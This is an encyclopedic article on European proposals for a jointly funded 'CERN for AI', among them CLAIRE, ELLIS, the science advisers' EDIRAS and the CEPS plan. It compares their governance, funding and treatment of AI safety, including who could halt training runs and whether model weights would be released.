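# Proposals for a European CERN for AI and their treatment of safety

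## The CERN model and what a "CERN for AI" would be

A "CERN for AI" is a large research facility for artificial intelligence that several countries would pay for together. It is named after CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which European states have run jointly since 1954 as a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and politicians have used the name for AI, usually to argue that countries should pool money, staff and computing power ("compute") because none of them can do the work alone. Some want a facility that provides researchers with compute. Others want one that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or one that studies how to keep such models under control. They also disagree about how much of the budget should go to safety and who could halt something dangerous.

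### How CERN works

Twelve states founded CERN under a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. The laboratory may not work for military purposes, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Membership does not depend on the EU, and five of the 25 member states (Israel, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) are outside it.

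CERN's highest authority is a council of its member states. Each state sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists, who share a single vote. Most decisions require a simple majority, although according to CERN's *Our Governance* the council aims for near-unanimity. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting. Starting a new research programme, or appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who manages the laboratory, requires two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member requires all of them to agree. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The council also appoints a committee of scientists, chosen for their eminence and without regard to nationality, to judge the scientific merit of proposed work.

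CERN's members pay according to their national income, averaged over three years, and the council can cap a large state's share or reduce a poor one's. For 2026 the members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN's published scale. Germany's share is 20.4%, the United Kingdom's 15.1%, France's 13.0% and Italy's 9.6%, which together make up nearly three-fifths of the total. Germany contributes about 120 times as much as Estonia, which pays 0.2%, but each has one vote. States pay only for the programmes they join, though every member must join at least one basic programme. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought.

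The money pays mostly for shared machinery, above all particle accelerators too expensive for one university and for many countries. CERN employs about 3,700 people on two main campuses, one on each side of the Swiss-French border, and more than 12,400 visiting scientists from institutions in over 80 countries use its facilities. CERN still has a duty to publish, and under its open science policy it requires its authors to make all their peer-reviewed articles free to read and releases data from its largest accelerator in stages.

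People disagree about which of these features matter for AI. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, the network of European AI laboratories formerly known as CLAIRE, name six that they think explain CERN's success: a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government or the European Commission, a governing body that mixes scientists and officials, stable long-term funding, physical concentration, and a flow of researchers who come for a time and then take home what they have learned. Physical concentration has divided the European proposals most visibly. Some would create a hub, a single central site for staff and sometimes computers, while others prefer a distributed institute, one organisation with people and equipment in several countries.

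### Four meanings of the phrase

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then at New York University, called for a CERN for AI in June 2017, at a United Nations summit in Geneva on using AI for good. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits him with being the first to propose the idea publicly. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) quotes him as saying that AI ideally "would be a public good, not something that's owned by one corporation". CERN had let physicists build equipment and test theories that neither industry nor ordinary academic budgets would have paid for. MIT Technology Review's *How Can We Optimize AI for the Greatest Good, Instead of Profit?* (2017) reports that Marcus wondered whether a similar body could do the same for AI.

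Marcus wrote in October 2023 that his first call had been about AI for medicine, where some problems were too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for the large companies. Safety was not its purpose, but by 2023 he favoured a CERN for AI safety, provided it dealt with present harms as well as long-term ones.

When a World Food Programme official asked in 2017 who would pay for a CERN for AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that it did not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Panellists At UN* reports. By 2024, the cost of equipment had become a main argument for the idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the large computer clusters behind frontier models with CERN's accelerators because both have high fixed costs that countries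 can share.

Sastry and colleagues also separate four things that a CERN for AI might do:

- It could provide computing power for any large AI research project, without an agenda of its own.
- It could train frontier models, with the aim of doing so safely and sharing the benefits widely.
- It could produce applications that serve the public, for example in clean energy or medical research.
- It could concentrate on safety, improving people's understanding of AI systems and their ability to control what the systems do.

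Marcus moved from the third meaning to the fourth in six years. The Commission uses the phrase in a sense closer to the first. Hoos and Irgens complain that it describes its planned AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models, as "akin to a CERN for AI".

The facility's safety duties depend on which of the four it is. A provider of computing power has to decide whose projects to admit. A builder of frontier models has to keep its own dangerous models secure, and a duty to publish like CERN's makes that harder. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and alter it. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that a frontier facility might keep the weights and let customers use the model remotely, or pass the weights to licensed bodies with very strong security. It would publish them only once the risks looked low enough, perhaps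 after better models had been released.

Their case for the frontier version is partly that a project answerable to many democratic governments has a more legitimate claim than a private company to make decisions that affect everybody. It might also be safer, because having fewer developers would reduce risk if each additional one brings large safety and security risks. They concede that this safety argument may fail, since several laboratories trying different safety methods could learn faster and share what they find. They also warn that, in the worst case, concentrating development in one organisation could let an oppressive government gain control of it.

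Sastry and colleagues also propose that the project could pause if any participating country voiced serious safety or security concerns before the next phase. CERN's members have no such general right. A state that dislikes a programme can vote against it, or leave once any minimum period has run out, but it cannot ordinarily stop the others from carrying on. The proposal would therefore depart from the CERN model, and it would be demanding because a single member could seek a pause for reasons that had little to do with safety. Sastry and colleagues do not say who would decide that a concern had been met, and they admit that there is no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body.

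### AI safety research and "trustworthy AI"

AI safety research, in the sense relevant here, is work on preventing serious failures, misuse or loss of control of advanced AI systems. EU documents more often speak of "trustworthy AI", a much wider term. It dates from guidelines that an expert group advising the Commission presented in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements:

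- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and keep a check on the system;
- technical robustness and safety, which covers security, accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, including an explanation of the system's decisions and notice to people that they are dealing with an AI;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
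- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, with audits and a means of redress.

The first two requirements overlap with safety research, the first because oversight is hard to reconcile with losing control. The rest mostly concern other things. The seven requirements describe properties that a finished system should have, and in 2020 the expert group turned them into a checklist that developers can use to assess themselves. Safety research, by contrast, looks for methods that may not exist yet, such as a reliable way to tell whether a very capable model will behave in use as it did in tests. A laboratory could spend heavily on privacy, fairness and explanation, correctly call this trustworthy AI, and employ nobody who works on loss of control. A proposal can therefore promise "trustworthy AI" without committing to any particular amount of safety research.

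### Who decides in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and spending programmes. The member states and the European Parliament then set the budget, within a long-term plan that normally runs for seven years. A facility that depends on EU money therefore needs the support of all three. Groups of states can also act without the rest, and the EU can take part in research programmes that several member states run.

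The proposals repeatedly mention two legal forms that already exist in EU law. One is the Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU creates under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research programme with partners. The member states' ministers adopt the founding regulation on a proposal from the Commission, after consulting Parliament. The regulation behind nine of these bodies describes public-private partnerships whose research money should come from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is also a Joint Undertaking.

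At least three member states must apply to create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which the Commission then establishes by a formal decision. The members write its statutes and pay into its budget, which EU and national grants can top up. Member states hold most of the votes, and other member states can join later on fair terms, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*. The European Commission's *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC* (2025) describes a consortium of this kind that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy set up in October 2025 for shared digital infrastructure.

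Neither form is a CERN in Hoos and Irgens's sense, because both are based on an EU legal act rather than a treaty of their own. The EDIC comes closer, since governments control it. A treaty offers distance from the Commission and commitments that outlast a budget cycle, but states have to negotiate and ratify it. CERN's convention opened for signature in July 1953, after more than a year of joint planning, and took effect in September 1954.

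### The proposals by date

CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* lists articles and reports on the idea from 2017 to 2023, many of them from outside Europe. In a survey of EU policy, Stix (2021) picks out three proposals for a European AI laboratory: a CERN for AI, CLAIRE and ELLIS. The main steps, with some later ones, are these:

- **June 2017:** Marcus calls for a CERN for AI in Geneva.
- **2018:** CLAIRE makes the idea part of its plan for European AI research.
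- **2018:** ELLIS, a group of machine-learning researchers, proposes a set of linked institutes.
- **February 2019:** CEPS, a Brussels think tank that later draws up its own plan, publishes two reports that CLAIRE includes in its list.
- **October 2023:** Marcus backs a version devoted to safety.
- **April 2024:** The Commission's scientific advisers recommend a distributed institute for AI in science.
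- **July 2024:** Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promises a European AI Research Council on CERN's pattern, a promise that the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes.
- **2024 and 2025:** The Centre for Future Generations, also a Brussels think tank, sets out its own design.
- **February 2025:** Von der Leyen says in Paris that she has launched the idea of a "CERN of AI".
- **2 December 2026:** Seven countries launch the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory.

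### Four questions about safety

Because the designs differ so much in purpose and size, a comparison of what they do about safety needs fixed questions.

In the design of a CERN for AI, "safety" may mean safety research as defined above, some or all of the seven requirements, or only that the facility will protect its own models and data.

**Who is responsible for safety?** A proposal has to name a person, a department or a board to answer this, because a statement that safety will be part of everything the facility does makes nobody in particular responsible.

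**What money or computing power is reserved for safety research?** The reservation can be a share of the budget or a number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). It might be protected by a rule like CERN's, which requires the approval of two-thirds of all members to change the definition of an approved programme. Without some protection, safety researchers must compete for chips with colleagues who are trying to finish a model.

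The CERN model gives little help in deciding who can stop a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or the release of a model to people outside the facility. CERN's council can end a programme but is required to meet only once a year, while a training run may be over in months. A facility that copied CERN's rules unchanged would in practice leave the decision to stop either one to its director, who would also be responsible for getting the model built.

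## CLAIRE's central hub and the ELLIS institutes

Two groups of European researchers published competing plans in 2018. On 24 April, a small group of machine-learning scientists called for a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), with institutes in several countries. On 18 June, 600 researchers from all areas of AI called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), with one central hub. Both groups thought Europe was falling behind the United States and China and losing its best people to American companies. They disagreed about which kinds of AI to back, and about whether scientists should have permanent posts at scattered institutes or make short stays at a single site.

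### The ELLIS letter

Twenty scientists signed the ELLIS letter, according to TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab*. They worked in Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Two prominent backers were Bernhard Schölkopf, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor at Cambridge. Ghahramani was himself an example of the problem, having become chief scientist at Uber after it bought a start-up he had co-founded. In a *Guardian* article that Delano reprinted, he said the new centres would have "not 10 researchers but hundreds".

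In their letter, which ELLIS (2018) now publishes in edited form, the signatories wrote that it was "extremely hard to attract outstanding researchers", though they did not think that Europe lacked money for AI research. American companies were trying to recruit nearly everybody at Europe's few leading groups. These companies paid more than universities and by then also allowed substantial freedom to do basic research. When professors left, fewer remained to train the next generation.

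The ELLIS signatories proposed an intergovernmental organisation modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which has laboratories in several countries. Each partner country would host and fund an ELLIS lab at one of its strongest research sites. A lab could grow to at least the size of a major Max Planck institute, with about €100 million of infrastructure and a budget rising to €30 million a year during the first ten years. The host country would also offer visitors free housing, childcare and international schools. The signatories meant to ask the EU, foundations and companies, as well as the host governments, to fund fellowships and doctoral students.

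Much of the letter is about jobs. A researcher could join straight after a doctorate, receive a decision on a permanent post within four years and rise to director without leaving ELLIS. Senior recruits would normally get permanent posts immediately. Researchers could split their time between ELLIS and a university or company laboratory. If they founded a start-up in a partner country based on their work, ELLIS would claim only a modest share. To protect appointments from national politics, the committee recruiting for each country would consist of scientists working in other countries.

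It is uncertain how many people this would have kept in Europe. The freedom to work part-time for a company removes one reason to leave a public post, but it does not close the gap in pay. In a position paper of May 2020, ELLIS acknowledged that even a full professorship at ETH Zurich or a Max Planck directorship, among the best academic jobs in Europe, would not be enough to attract some scientists from the United States.

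The letter also changed after publication. In an early version, ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, the signatories expected France and Germany to form the core of the organisation and start in 2018. They planned a meeting of scientists and senior decision makers, possibly that July or September. The edited version gives no country a leading role, and its next steps are a fellowship programme and a joint doctoral programme, both of which scientists could start without a treaty.

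### How the institute became a network of units

In December 2018, leading machine-learning scientists met in Montreal and founded a society to build ELLIS themselves (ELLIS, 2018). By May 2020 they had set up 11 fellowship programmes, on subjects from learning theory to health and climate science, issued an open call for "units", and planned a Europe-wide doctoral programme.

An ELLIS unit is usually a research group at an existing university or institute. To qualify, it had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years and contribute at least €300,000 a year to shared activities such as exchanges and workshops. A timeline by ELLIS (2021) lists 17 units in the first round and 30 by September 2020. *AI Foundation Models* (ELLIS, 2023) puts the number at 39 and says the units had committed more than €300 million of their own money for an initial five years.

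The 39 ELLIS units are an achievement for a volunteer effort, but they are much less than the letter asked for. A unit's minimum annual funding is a twentieth of what the signatories wanted for one mature lab. Together, the units had pledged about €60 million a year, enough to run two such labs. It is also hard to know how much of this money was new, since most units belong to, and are funded by, institutions that already existed.

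The founders still hoped for government backing. They conceded in 2020 that the path to an intergovernmental organisation was "more complex" and listed several possible routes, including a working group of willing countries, joint ventures between existing institutes, money from rich regions and private philanthropy. Regional governments responded fastest. The German state of Baden-Württemberg reserved funds for an institute, and its premier, Winfried Kretschmann, endorsed the letter's main demands, including guest houses for foreign visitors. In 2019 he met researchers from ten countries in Stuttgart, where, according to ELLIS, they discussed what Europe's machine-learning research needed. The state also earmarked up to €100 million to co-finance AI projects, and the German science news service idw reported that this included support for ELLIS. Bavaria and the region of Valencia made similar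 commitments. ELLIS also won €12 million from the EU for a network of excellence.

An institute that one state pays for can hire good people and give them good conditions, which was most of what the letter was about, but it does not bind other countries to anything. In June 2023, more than five years after the letter, ELLIS was still asking governments for an intergovernmental organisation with centres in all parts of Europe.

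### CLAIRE's three layers

The ELLIS letter prompted CLAIRE, at least according to ELLIS. Researchers in AI fields outside machine learning read it and wanted a plan that included them too. Three of them drew one up: Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). According to DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, the first signatories included leading researchers from 20 European countries. Support grew to more than 2,100 experts within ninety days, according to CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023), a statement published five years later.

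The plan was meant to cover "all of AI" and "all of Europe", with a focus on what the founders called human-centred AI, which adds to people's abilities rather than replacing them. Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek describe the plan's three layers in *A European Vision for AI*.

The outermost layer was a network of new and existing research laboratories that would agree on the fundamental questions and work on them together. Researchers would keep full academic freedom, but the network would maintain a common list of important problems and promising approaches, as physicists do. A substantial part of the money would go to scientists based on their past work, without long proposals. The model was a German scheme that gives established researchers up to €1.25 million on the basis of a five-page application.

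Some of these laboratories would become centres of excellence, the middle layer. They would be spread across the EU and close partners such as Norway and Switzerland, and each would support the network's members in its region. Their scientists would hold second appointments and spend part of their time at other centres or the hub.

The hub was the innermost layer and the one that reminded people of CERN. It would have a large data and computer centre, which CLAIRE's short summary of the plan called "Google-scale", as well as robotics laboratories and test sites for self-driving vehicles, farming and automated experiments. Programmers, technicians and other support staff would work there permanently, while scientists would visit for limited periods. Hoos and colleagues compared this to an extended version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet. CLAIRE's web page *A European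 Vision for AI*, which has the same title as the founding text, says that the hub would not be "an elitist AI institute with permanent scientific staff".

The reason was partly political. A hub that hired the best scientists outright would take them from the universities whose support it needed, and governments might see it as a threat to their national programmes. Hoos told Times Higher Education in 2020 that the hub would host up to 800 researchers, who would agree to spend some of their time there in return for sizeable grants. He said they would be "surrounded by the top people" whenever they were there.

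Temporary posts are better suited to exchanging ideas than to long engineering projects. In 2018 this mattered little, because CLAIRE's laboratories were to carry out the large projects and the hub would only coordinate them, combine the results and scale them up. Hoos and colleagues described CLAIRE as the distributed "CERN for AI", and expected it to be less centralised than CERN because AI had "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility". The hub was therefore a smaller part of the original plan than one might think from the later argument about it.

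CLAIRE deliberately left the organisation and financing undefined. Its short summary gives only an order of magnitude for the funding, about ten times that of a FET Flagship (an EU research programme worth roughly €1 billion over ten years), for at least a decade. That is roughly €1 billion a year, close to CERN's budget. The EU, national governments and industry would all contribute, in proportions the summary does not give.

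### Where the two designs differ

CLAIRE and ELLIS each thought the other was making a scientific mistake in its choice of fields. CLAIRE wanted to fund machine learning together with older branches of AI such as logical reasoning, planning and search. Luc De Raedt, a professor in Leuven who supported CLAIRE, compared an exclusive focus on deep learning to expecting the invention of rubber tyres to produce better engines. The ELLIS signatories answered that learning-based methods were driving the current revolution and were "our best chance to approach human-level general intelligence". In 2020 ELLIS also complained that the expert group behind the trustworthy AI guidelines, which was then advising the Commission, was biased towards classical rule-based AI. Francesca Rossi, a member of that group, publicly supported CLAIRE.

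Developments so far have favored ELLIS's side of that argument. The leading general-purpose models come from very large-scale machine learning, and the other areas of AI that CLAIRE wanted to keep in balance with it have mostly become things such models do or tools they use. But CLAIRE's supporters also wanted breadth because they thought people could more easily understand and check systems that reason in explicit steps than systems that only learn from data, and progress in capabilities does not refute that.

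Large models changed the disagreement about sites. Nuria Oliver, an ELLIS board member, told Times Higher Education that her group wanted a network like EMBL, and ELLIS's scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, doubted that a single organisation could meet all the needs people grouped under AI. By June 2023 ELLIS accepted that computers had to be in one place, because developers could not split the training of a large model across distant locations. It asked for at least one very large computing centre and preferably several. But it saw no reason to move the scientists, arguing that computing centres should go where energy is cheap and clean and that researchers often do not know where their programs are running.

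Physicists gather at CERN partly because the equipment is there, but AI researchers can use a distant computer from their own desks, which weakens CLAIRE's comparison with CERN. CLAIRE's remaining argument is that people who work next to each other may produce ideas they would not have had apart, which Hoos calls "critical mass". This is plausible, and AI companies do concentrate their staff, but CLAIRE's founding texts cite the example of CERN and offer no evidence from AI. ELLIS made an equally untested prediction in 2023. It said that the host country of a central site would most likely absorb large parts of future EU funding without attracting the talent, and that scientists at Europe's liveliest centres might then even consider moving overseas. CLAIRE's visiting system addresses the concern about talent fairly well because nobody has to move, but it does not address the concern about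 funding.

The contracts differ because ELLIS and CLAIRE had different ideas of how to stop the brain drain. ELLIS wanted to win over particular individuals by offering them permanent posts with as much freedom as possible, an approach that depends on a small number of very good appointments. CLAIRE wanted to make researchers' existing laboratories more attractive with shared equipment and regular access to colleagues, which depends on building a hub that people want to visit.

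Funding was probably the main practical difference between the two. Each ELLIS country would pay for its own lab, so two countries could begin without the others, and when none did, single universities and regions could start on a smaller scale. CLAIRE's hub, the most important part of its plan, could not be built in parts, so CLAIRE needed a large joint commitment before it could open the hub. In 2023 it was still asking for one.

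The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals as complementary, and some scientists supported both. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, for example, backed CLAIRE publicly and headed an ELLIS unit. But these endorsements did not settle what governments should fund. When the Commission suggested a "lighthouse centre" for AI in 2020, Hoos took it as support for CLAIRE's hub. In 2023, ELLIS was calling for a "multi-centric AI lighthouse".

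### The €100 billion moonshot

ChatGPT made CLAIRE's argument more urgent. In a CLAIRE statement of 26 June 2023, Hoos and Irgens wrote that EU investment in AI had "mostly failed" because the Commission had spread fairly modest sums over many projects and expected coordination to make up for it. Meanwhile, a few foreign companies had built general-purpose models that Europeans were coming to depend on. Hoos and Irgens compared the situation with the sequencing of the human genome in the 1990s, when Celera Genomics pursued the work for profit while a large public project kept the knowledge open to everyone.

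On 7 November 2023, CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of about 250 robotics companies and research institutions, published *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*. It aimed to give Europe's citizens, industries and public bodies "trustworthy European alternatives" to foreign generative AI systems by the end of the decade. The term "generative" covered systems like ChatGPT that people can use for many tasks without much expertise. The two associations were especially interested in models that control robots or otherwise act in the physical world.

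A CERN for AI would lead the work. As in 2018, it would be the hub of a wide network, with large-scale computing and data, test facilities, and visiting experts who would return home after a fixed stay. It would also hold curated datasets, including sensitive data. The 2018 hub was meant to be a place for researchers to meet and share equipment, but the 2023 hub was supposed to help produce working alternatives to some of the world's most advanced systems within about six years. CLAIRE and euRobotics called for permanent on-site expertise to run and use the facilities, but they did not say how a changing team of visitors would build and maintain a large model.

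They estimated the public money required at roughly €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, or about €16.7 billion a year. By their comparison, the annual sum was a tenth of the EU budget, 12 times CERN's and 73% of NASA's. It was also about 17 times the annual sum CLAIRE had suggested in 2018. EU member states and associated countries, including the United Kingdom, would pay, and Canada, Japan and possibly the United States might join.

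The three-page proposal does not break down the €100 billion by purpose or country, or specify the organisation's legal form or site. Spending was to begin within two months of publication, partway through an EU budget that governments had already agreed. CLAIRE and euRobotics described the proposal as "a wakeup call" and may have meant it mainly as a call to think on a larger scale. In a statement in AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI "moonshot" proposal* (2023), Hoos, then chair of CLAIRE's board, pointed to CERN and the European Space Agency as proof that Europe could carry out such projects.

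The proposal says a moonshot should be "easily assessed as complete", but its goal is hard to test because it does not specify how capable the European alternatives would have to be. Matching the ChatGPT of 2023 by 2030 would be far easier than matching the best foreign model of 2030.

### What the proposals reserve for safety

CLAIRE's founding text comes closest to AI safety research in two places. One is a paragraph on the social impact of AI, where Hoos and colleagues call for work on open issues "such as fairness, transparency, explainability and value alignment". Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, and it is a central problem of safety research. Hoos and colleagues list it last, after three topics that belong to trustworthy AI, and don't explain how researchers would study it.

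The other passage is more unusual for its time. In 2018, Hoos and colleagues, the founders of CLAIRE, wanted European scientists to issue an "AI manifesto", like the one in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned about nuclear weapons in 1955. The AI manifesto would set "limits of responsible use" and define how to assess whether AI systems complied with them. It would also anticipate the consequences of deploying specialised systems "as well as of creating general, human-level AI". The harms they listed were bias, inequity, manipulation, invasion of privacy and job loss. They did not name loss of control as a danger.

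Some of CLAIRE's supporters went further. In CLAIRE's *Quotes*, Giuseppe De Giacomo of Sapienza University in Rome warned that systems able to reprogram themselves carried significant risks, and that "we must be able to balance power with safety". He wanted such systems to follow specifications written by people and behave in ways people could understand and analyse. This is a research programme in AI safety, but it appears in one scientist's endorsement and is not part of the plan.

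The ELLIS letter does not contain the word "safety". Its nearest equivalent is a hope that "European values should help shape" the impact of the technological revolution. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian machine-learning pioneer, used slightly stronger wording when he endorsed the letter, hoping that Europe would help steer the world "towards a responsible development of AI". Cyber Valley, an AI research partnership in Baden-Württemberg, quoted him in its notice *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*.

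By the time of the moonshot, safety meant the EU's trustworthiness requirements. CLAIRE and euRobotics promised "AI systems that satisfy the seven trustworthiness criteria defined by the European Union", and wanted them "fit to be used safely and effectively" in hospitals and factories. The proposal's title includes the words "Safe Physical Interaction with the Real World". Engineers use "safety" in this sense for machinery, and it is the right sense for a robot working beside people. The proposal also mentions "badly made or malevolent AI" once, as a challenge too important to leave to companies, but does not explain what malevolent AI would be or how to defend against it.

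The promise to satisfy the seven criteria is demanding if taken literally. CLAIRE had argued in June that existing generative systems failed to meet them and that nobody understood these systems' weaknesses well. If so, meeting the criteria required new research, and a serious plan would have specified who would do it. The proposal includes no programme for this research, no tests of whether a system meets the criteria, and no examiner to judge the results.

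None of the three texts names a person, department or board responsible for safety. CLAIRE's vision assigns the duty to European AI researchers as a profession, who "have a responsibility to exercise leadership in this area". ELLIS planned an international advisory committee but gave it a role only in recruitment. The moonshot was to bring critical technology "under European democratic control", which is a reason for public ownership but does not specify which public body would exercise that control.

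None of the three proposals reserves any funding or GPU-hours for safety. CLAIRE's work on value alignment would have had to compete for funds with farming, transport, medicine and everything else in the plan. The €30 million a year for an ELLIS lab was for basic machine learning research on subjects the scientists would choose. Even 1% of the moonshot's budget would have been €1 billion, a very large sum for safety research in 2023.

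None of the designs gives anyone the power to stop a training run or a release. CLAIRE's manifesto might have persuaded people, as the 1955 manifesto persuaded some, but it could not have forced anyone to stop. ELLIS's rules favored release, requiring work done there to be "openly publishable" except for projects that part-time fellows ran with their home institutions.

It would be unfair to judge the 2018 texts too harshly on this last point. Nobody was then training models that a laboratory might have good reason to keep secret, and open publication was (and mostly still is) a healthy rule for public science. By 2023 secrecy had become a real question, and ELLIS argued that openness lets independent researchers find weaknesses quickly. It conceded that open models could also make misuse easier, but argued that history showed the benefits of openness outweigh the risks.

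That history is mostly of scientific papers and ordinary software. Developers can repair a flaw in a program and ask users to update it, but they cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues would keep a frontier model's weights private until the risks look low. ELLIS wanted computers big enough to train "the next generation of foundation models", so its own organisation would have had to decide whether to release such weights. The ELLIS statement contains no procedure for cases where the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

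### What the scientists said about catastrophic risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hoos signed it. In the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*, he said that researchers should use the pause to better understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation would minimise the risks. His argument for caution is based on researchers' limited understanding of these systems and does not depend on any particular prediction of catastrophe.

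Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, who headed the Zurich unit when ELLIS launched its first 30 units (ELLIS, 2020), disagreed about the remedy. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, he doubted anyone could enforce a pause, because the commercial and strategic interests behind the technology were too large. As the headline suggests, he and his colleague Alexander Ilic also thought a freeze would carry its own risks.

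The division within ELLIS became clearer two months later, when Hutter, the head of the Freiburg unit, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, who had endorsed the ELLIS letter and reviewed the proposals for ELLIS's fellowship programmes, also signed.

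The ELLIS board took nearly the opposite position on 12 June. In *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI* (2023), it accepted that the recent open letters had raised some relevant concerns, but complained that they contributed to "apocalyptic visions of AI". The board wrote that nobody could guarantee such visions were impossible, but it objected that a focus on a hypothetical uncontrollable AI "may divert attention" from harms that AI was already causing or about to cause. These harms included the power of a few companies, discrimination, inaccurate and opaque systems, invasion of privacy, job losses, manipulation and carbon emissions.

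The board said it did not claim to speak for all of ELLIS, and Hutter's signature shows that it could not have done so. It argued that concern about extinction draws attention away from problems such as discrimination and privacy, but offered no evidence that work on them had been reduced. A laboratory with a budget can pay for both. The argument is stronger in politics, where ministers may take up only one or two issues at a time. The board did want research on risk. It said there was an increasingly apparent need for independent public laboratories to find solutions to the problems on its list, which did not include loss of control.

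CLAIRE's own statement two weeks later mentioned neither extinction nor a pause, although Hoos co-wrote it. He evidently saw no conflict between signing a call for a pause and campaigning for a very large European project, and there need not be one, since a public laboratory might be the best place to study the weaknesses that worried him. But the moonshot he presented in November, eight months after he had asked the whole industry to pause, included no rule under which the European laboratory itself would pause.

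## The science advisers' distributed institute and the CEPS plan

By the end of 2023, CLAIRE and ELLIS had been asking governments for a joint laboratory for more than five years. The next proposal came on 15 April 2024, when the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, seven scientists who advise the European Commission, recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). In July, Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS proposed merging EDIRAS, CLAIRE's moonshot and a fund for public digital infrastructure into one programme in *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The advisers mainly wanted to give scientists in every field the means to use AI, while Renda wanted Europe to develop its own AI and get it into laboratories, factories and public services.

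### How the advisers arrived at EDIRAS

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, asked the advisers how the EU could speed up a "responsible uptake" of AI in science. She did not ask who should build the most capable models. Nicole Grobert, the Oxford nanomaterials professor who chaired the group, said such advice usually takes a year but that this time "the pressure to finish was enormous", according to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024).

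The work produced three documents in 2024, all titled *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU*. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued the advice itself, and SAPEA, a consortium that represents about 110 European academies, produced an evidence review and a foresight workshop report. The purpose of the institute changed a good deal between the workshop and the advice.

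At the October 2023 workshop, 27 experts imagined a "BRAIN Institute" (for Brussels AI Network) inspired by CERN and the MIT Media Lab. It would have a central hub and satellite centres across Europe. Its main aim would be to study AI itself and make it robust and fair, and its researchers would focus on explaining what AI systems do rather than making algorithms faster.

SAPEA's working group then suggested two institutions. A European "AI super-centre" would do AI research in the public interest and open its equipment to scientists in other fields. A separate institute, "AI for social protection", would look for dangers, monitor how people might misuse AI, and report regularly to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models. It would also exchange information with similar bodies abroad. Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes at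 the time. Where research could help someone make a biological weapon, the institute might recommend limits on publication and restrict access to trusted researchers.

The advisers kept the first institution, EDIRAS, which would support research "with AI" in any discipline, especially those where few people yet use it, and would have no single flagship goal. They recommended replacing the protection institute with a smaller "node" to monitor AI in research. Their examples of risks were results that nobody can reproduce or interpret, misuse in scholarly communication, and companies' unfair appropriation of scientific knowledge. They left AI in general to the AI Office. That was a reasonable reading of Vestager's question, but it removed most of the safety work that SAPEA's group had proposed.

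### What researchers would get

The case for EDIRAS starts from a gap in resources. SAPEA cites estimates that industry spent $340 billion on AI in 2021, while the European Commission spent $1.2 billion, and that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Scientists without the means to train large models must rent or borrow them from companies that seldom disclose code or training data. The advisers hoped a European institute would help "rebalance the situation", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Create European institute for AI research, Brussels told*.

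EDIRAS would give researchers "massive" computing power, a cloud service, a store of clean and responsibly collected datasets, and access to specialists from other disciplines. An advisory and skills unit would develop standards for good research practice and run training. Anyone employed by a publicly funded university or non-profit research institute could use these services, in any field from history to physics. Alongside EDIRAS, a new European AI in Science Council would distribute research funding quickly enough to respond to developments abroad. The advisers also wanted funding for AI tools made for science, such as research assistants and models trained on scientific data.

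EuroHPC would supply the computing power. It already gave European researchers free time on its supercomputers, but the advisers found that many scholars, "including top AI experts", barely knew how to access or use existing facilities. Part of the problem was a lack of information and training, which cost far less to provide than chips.

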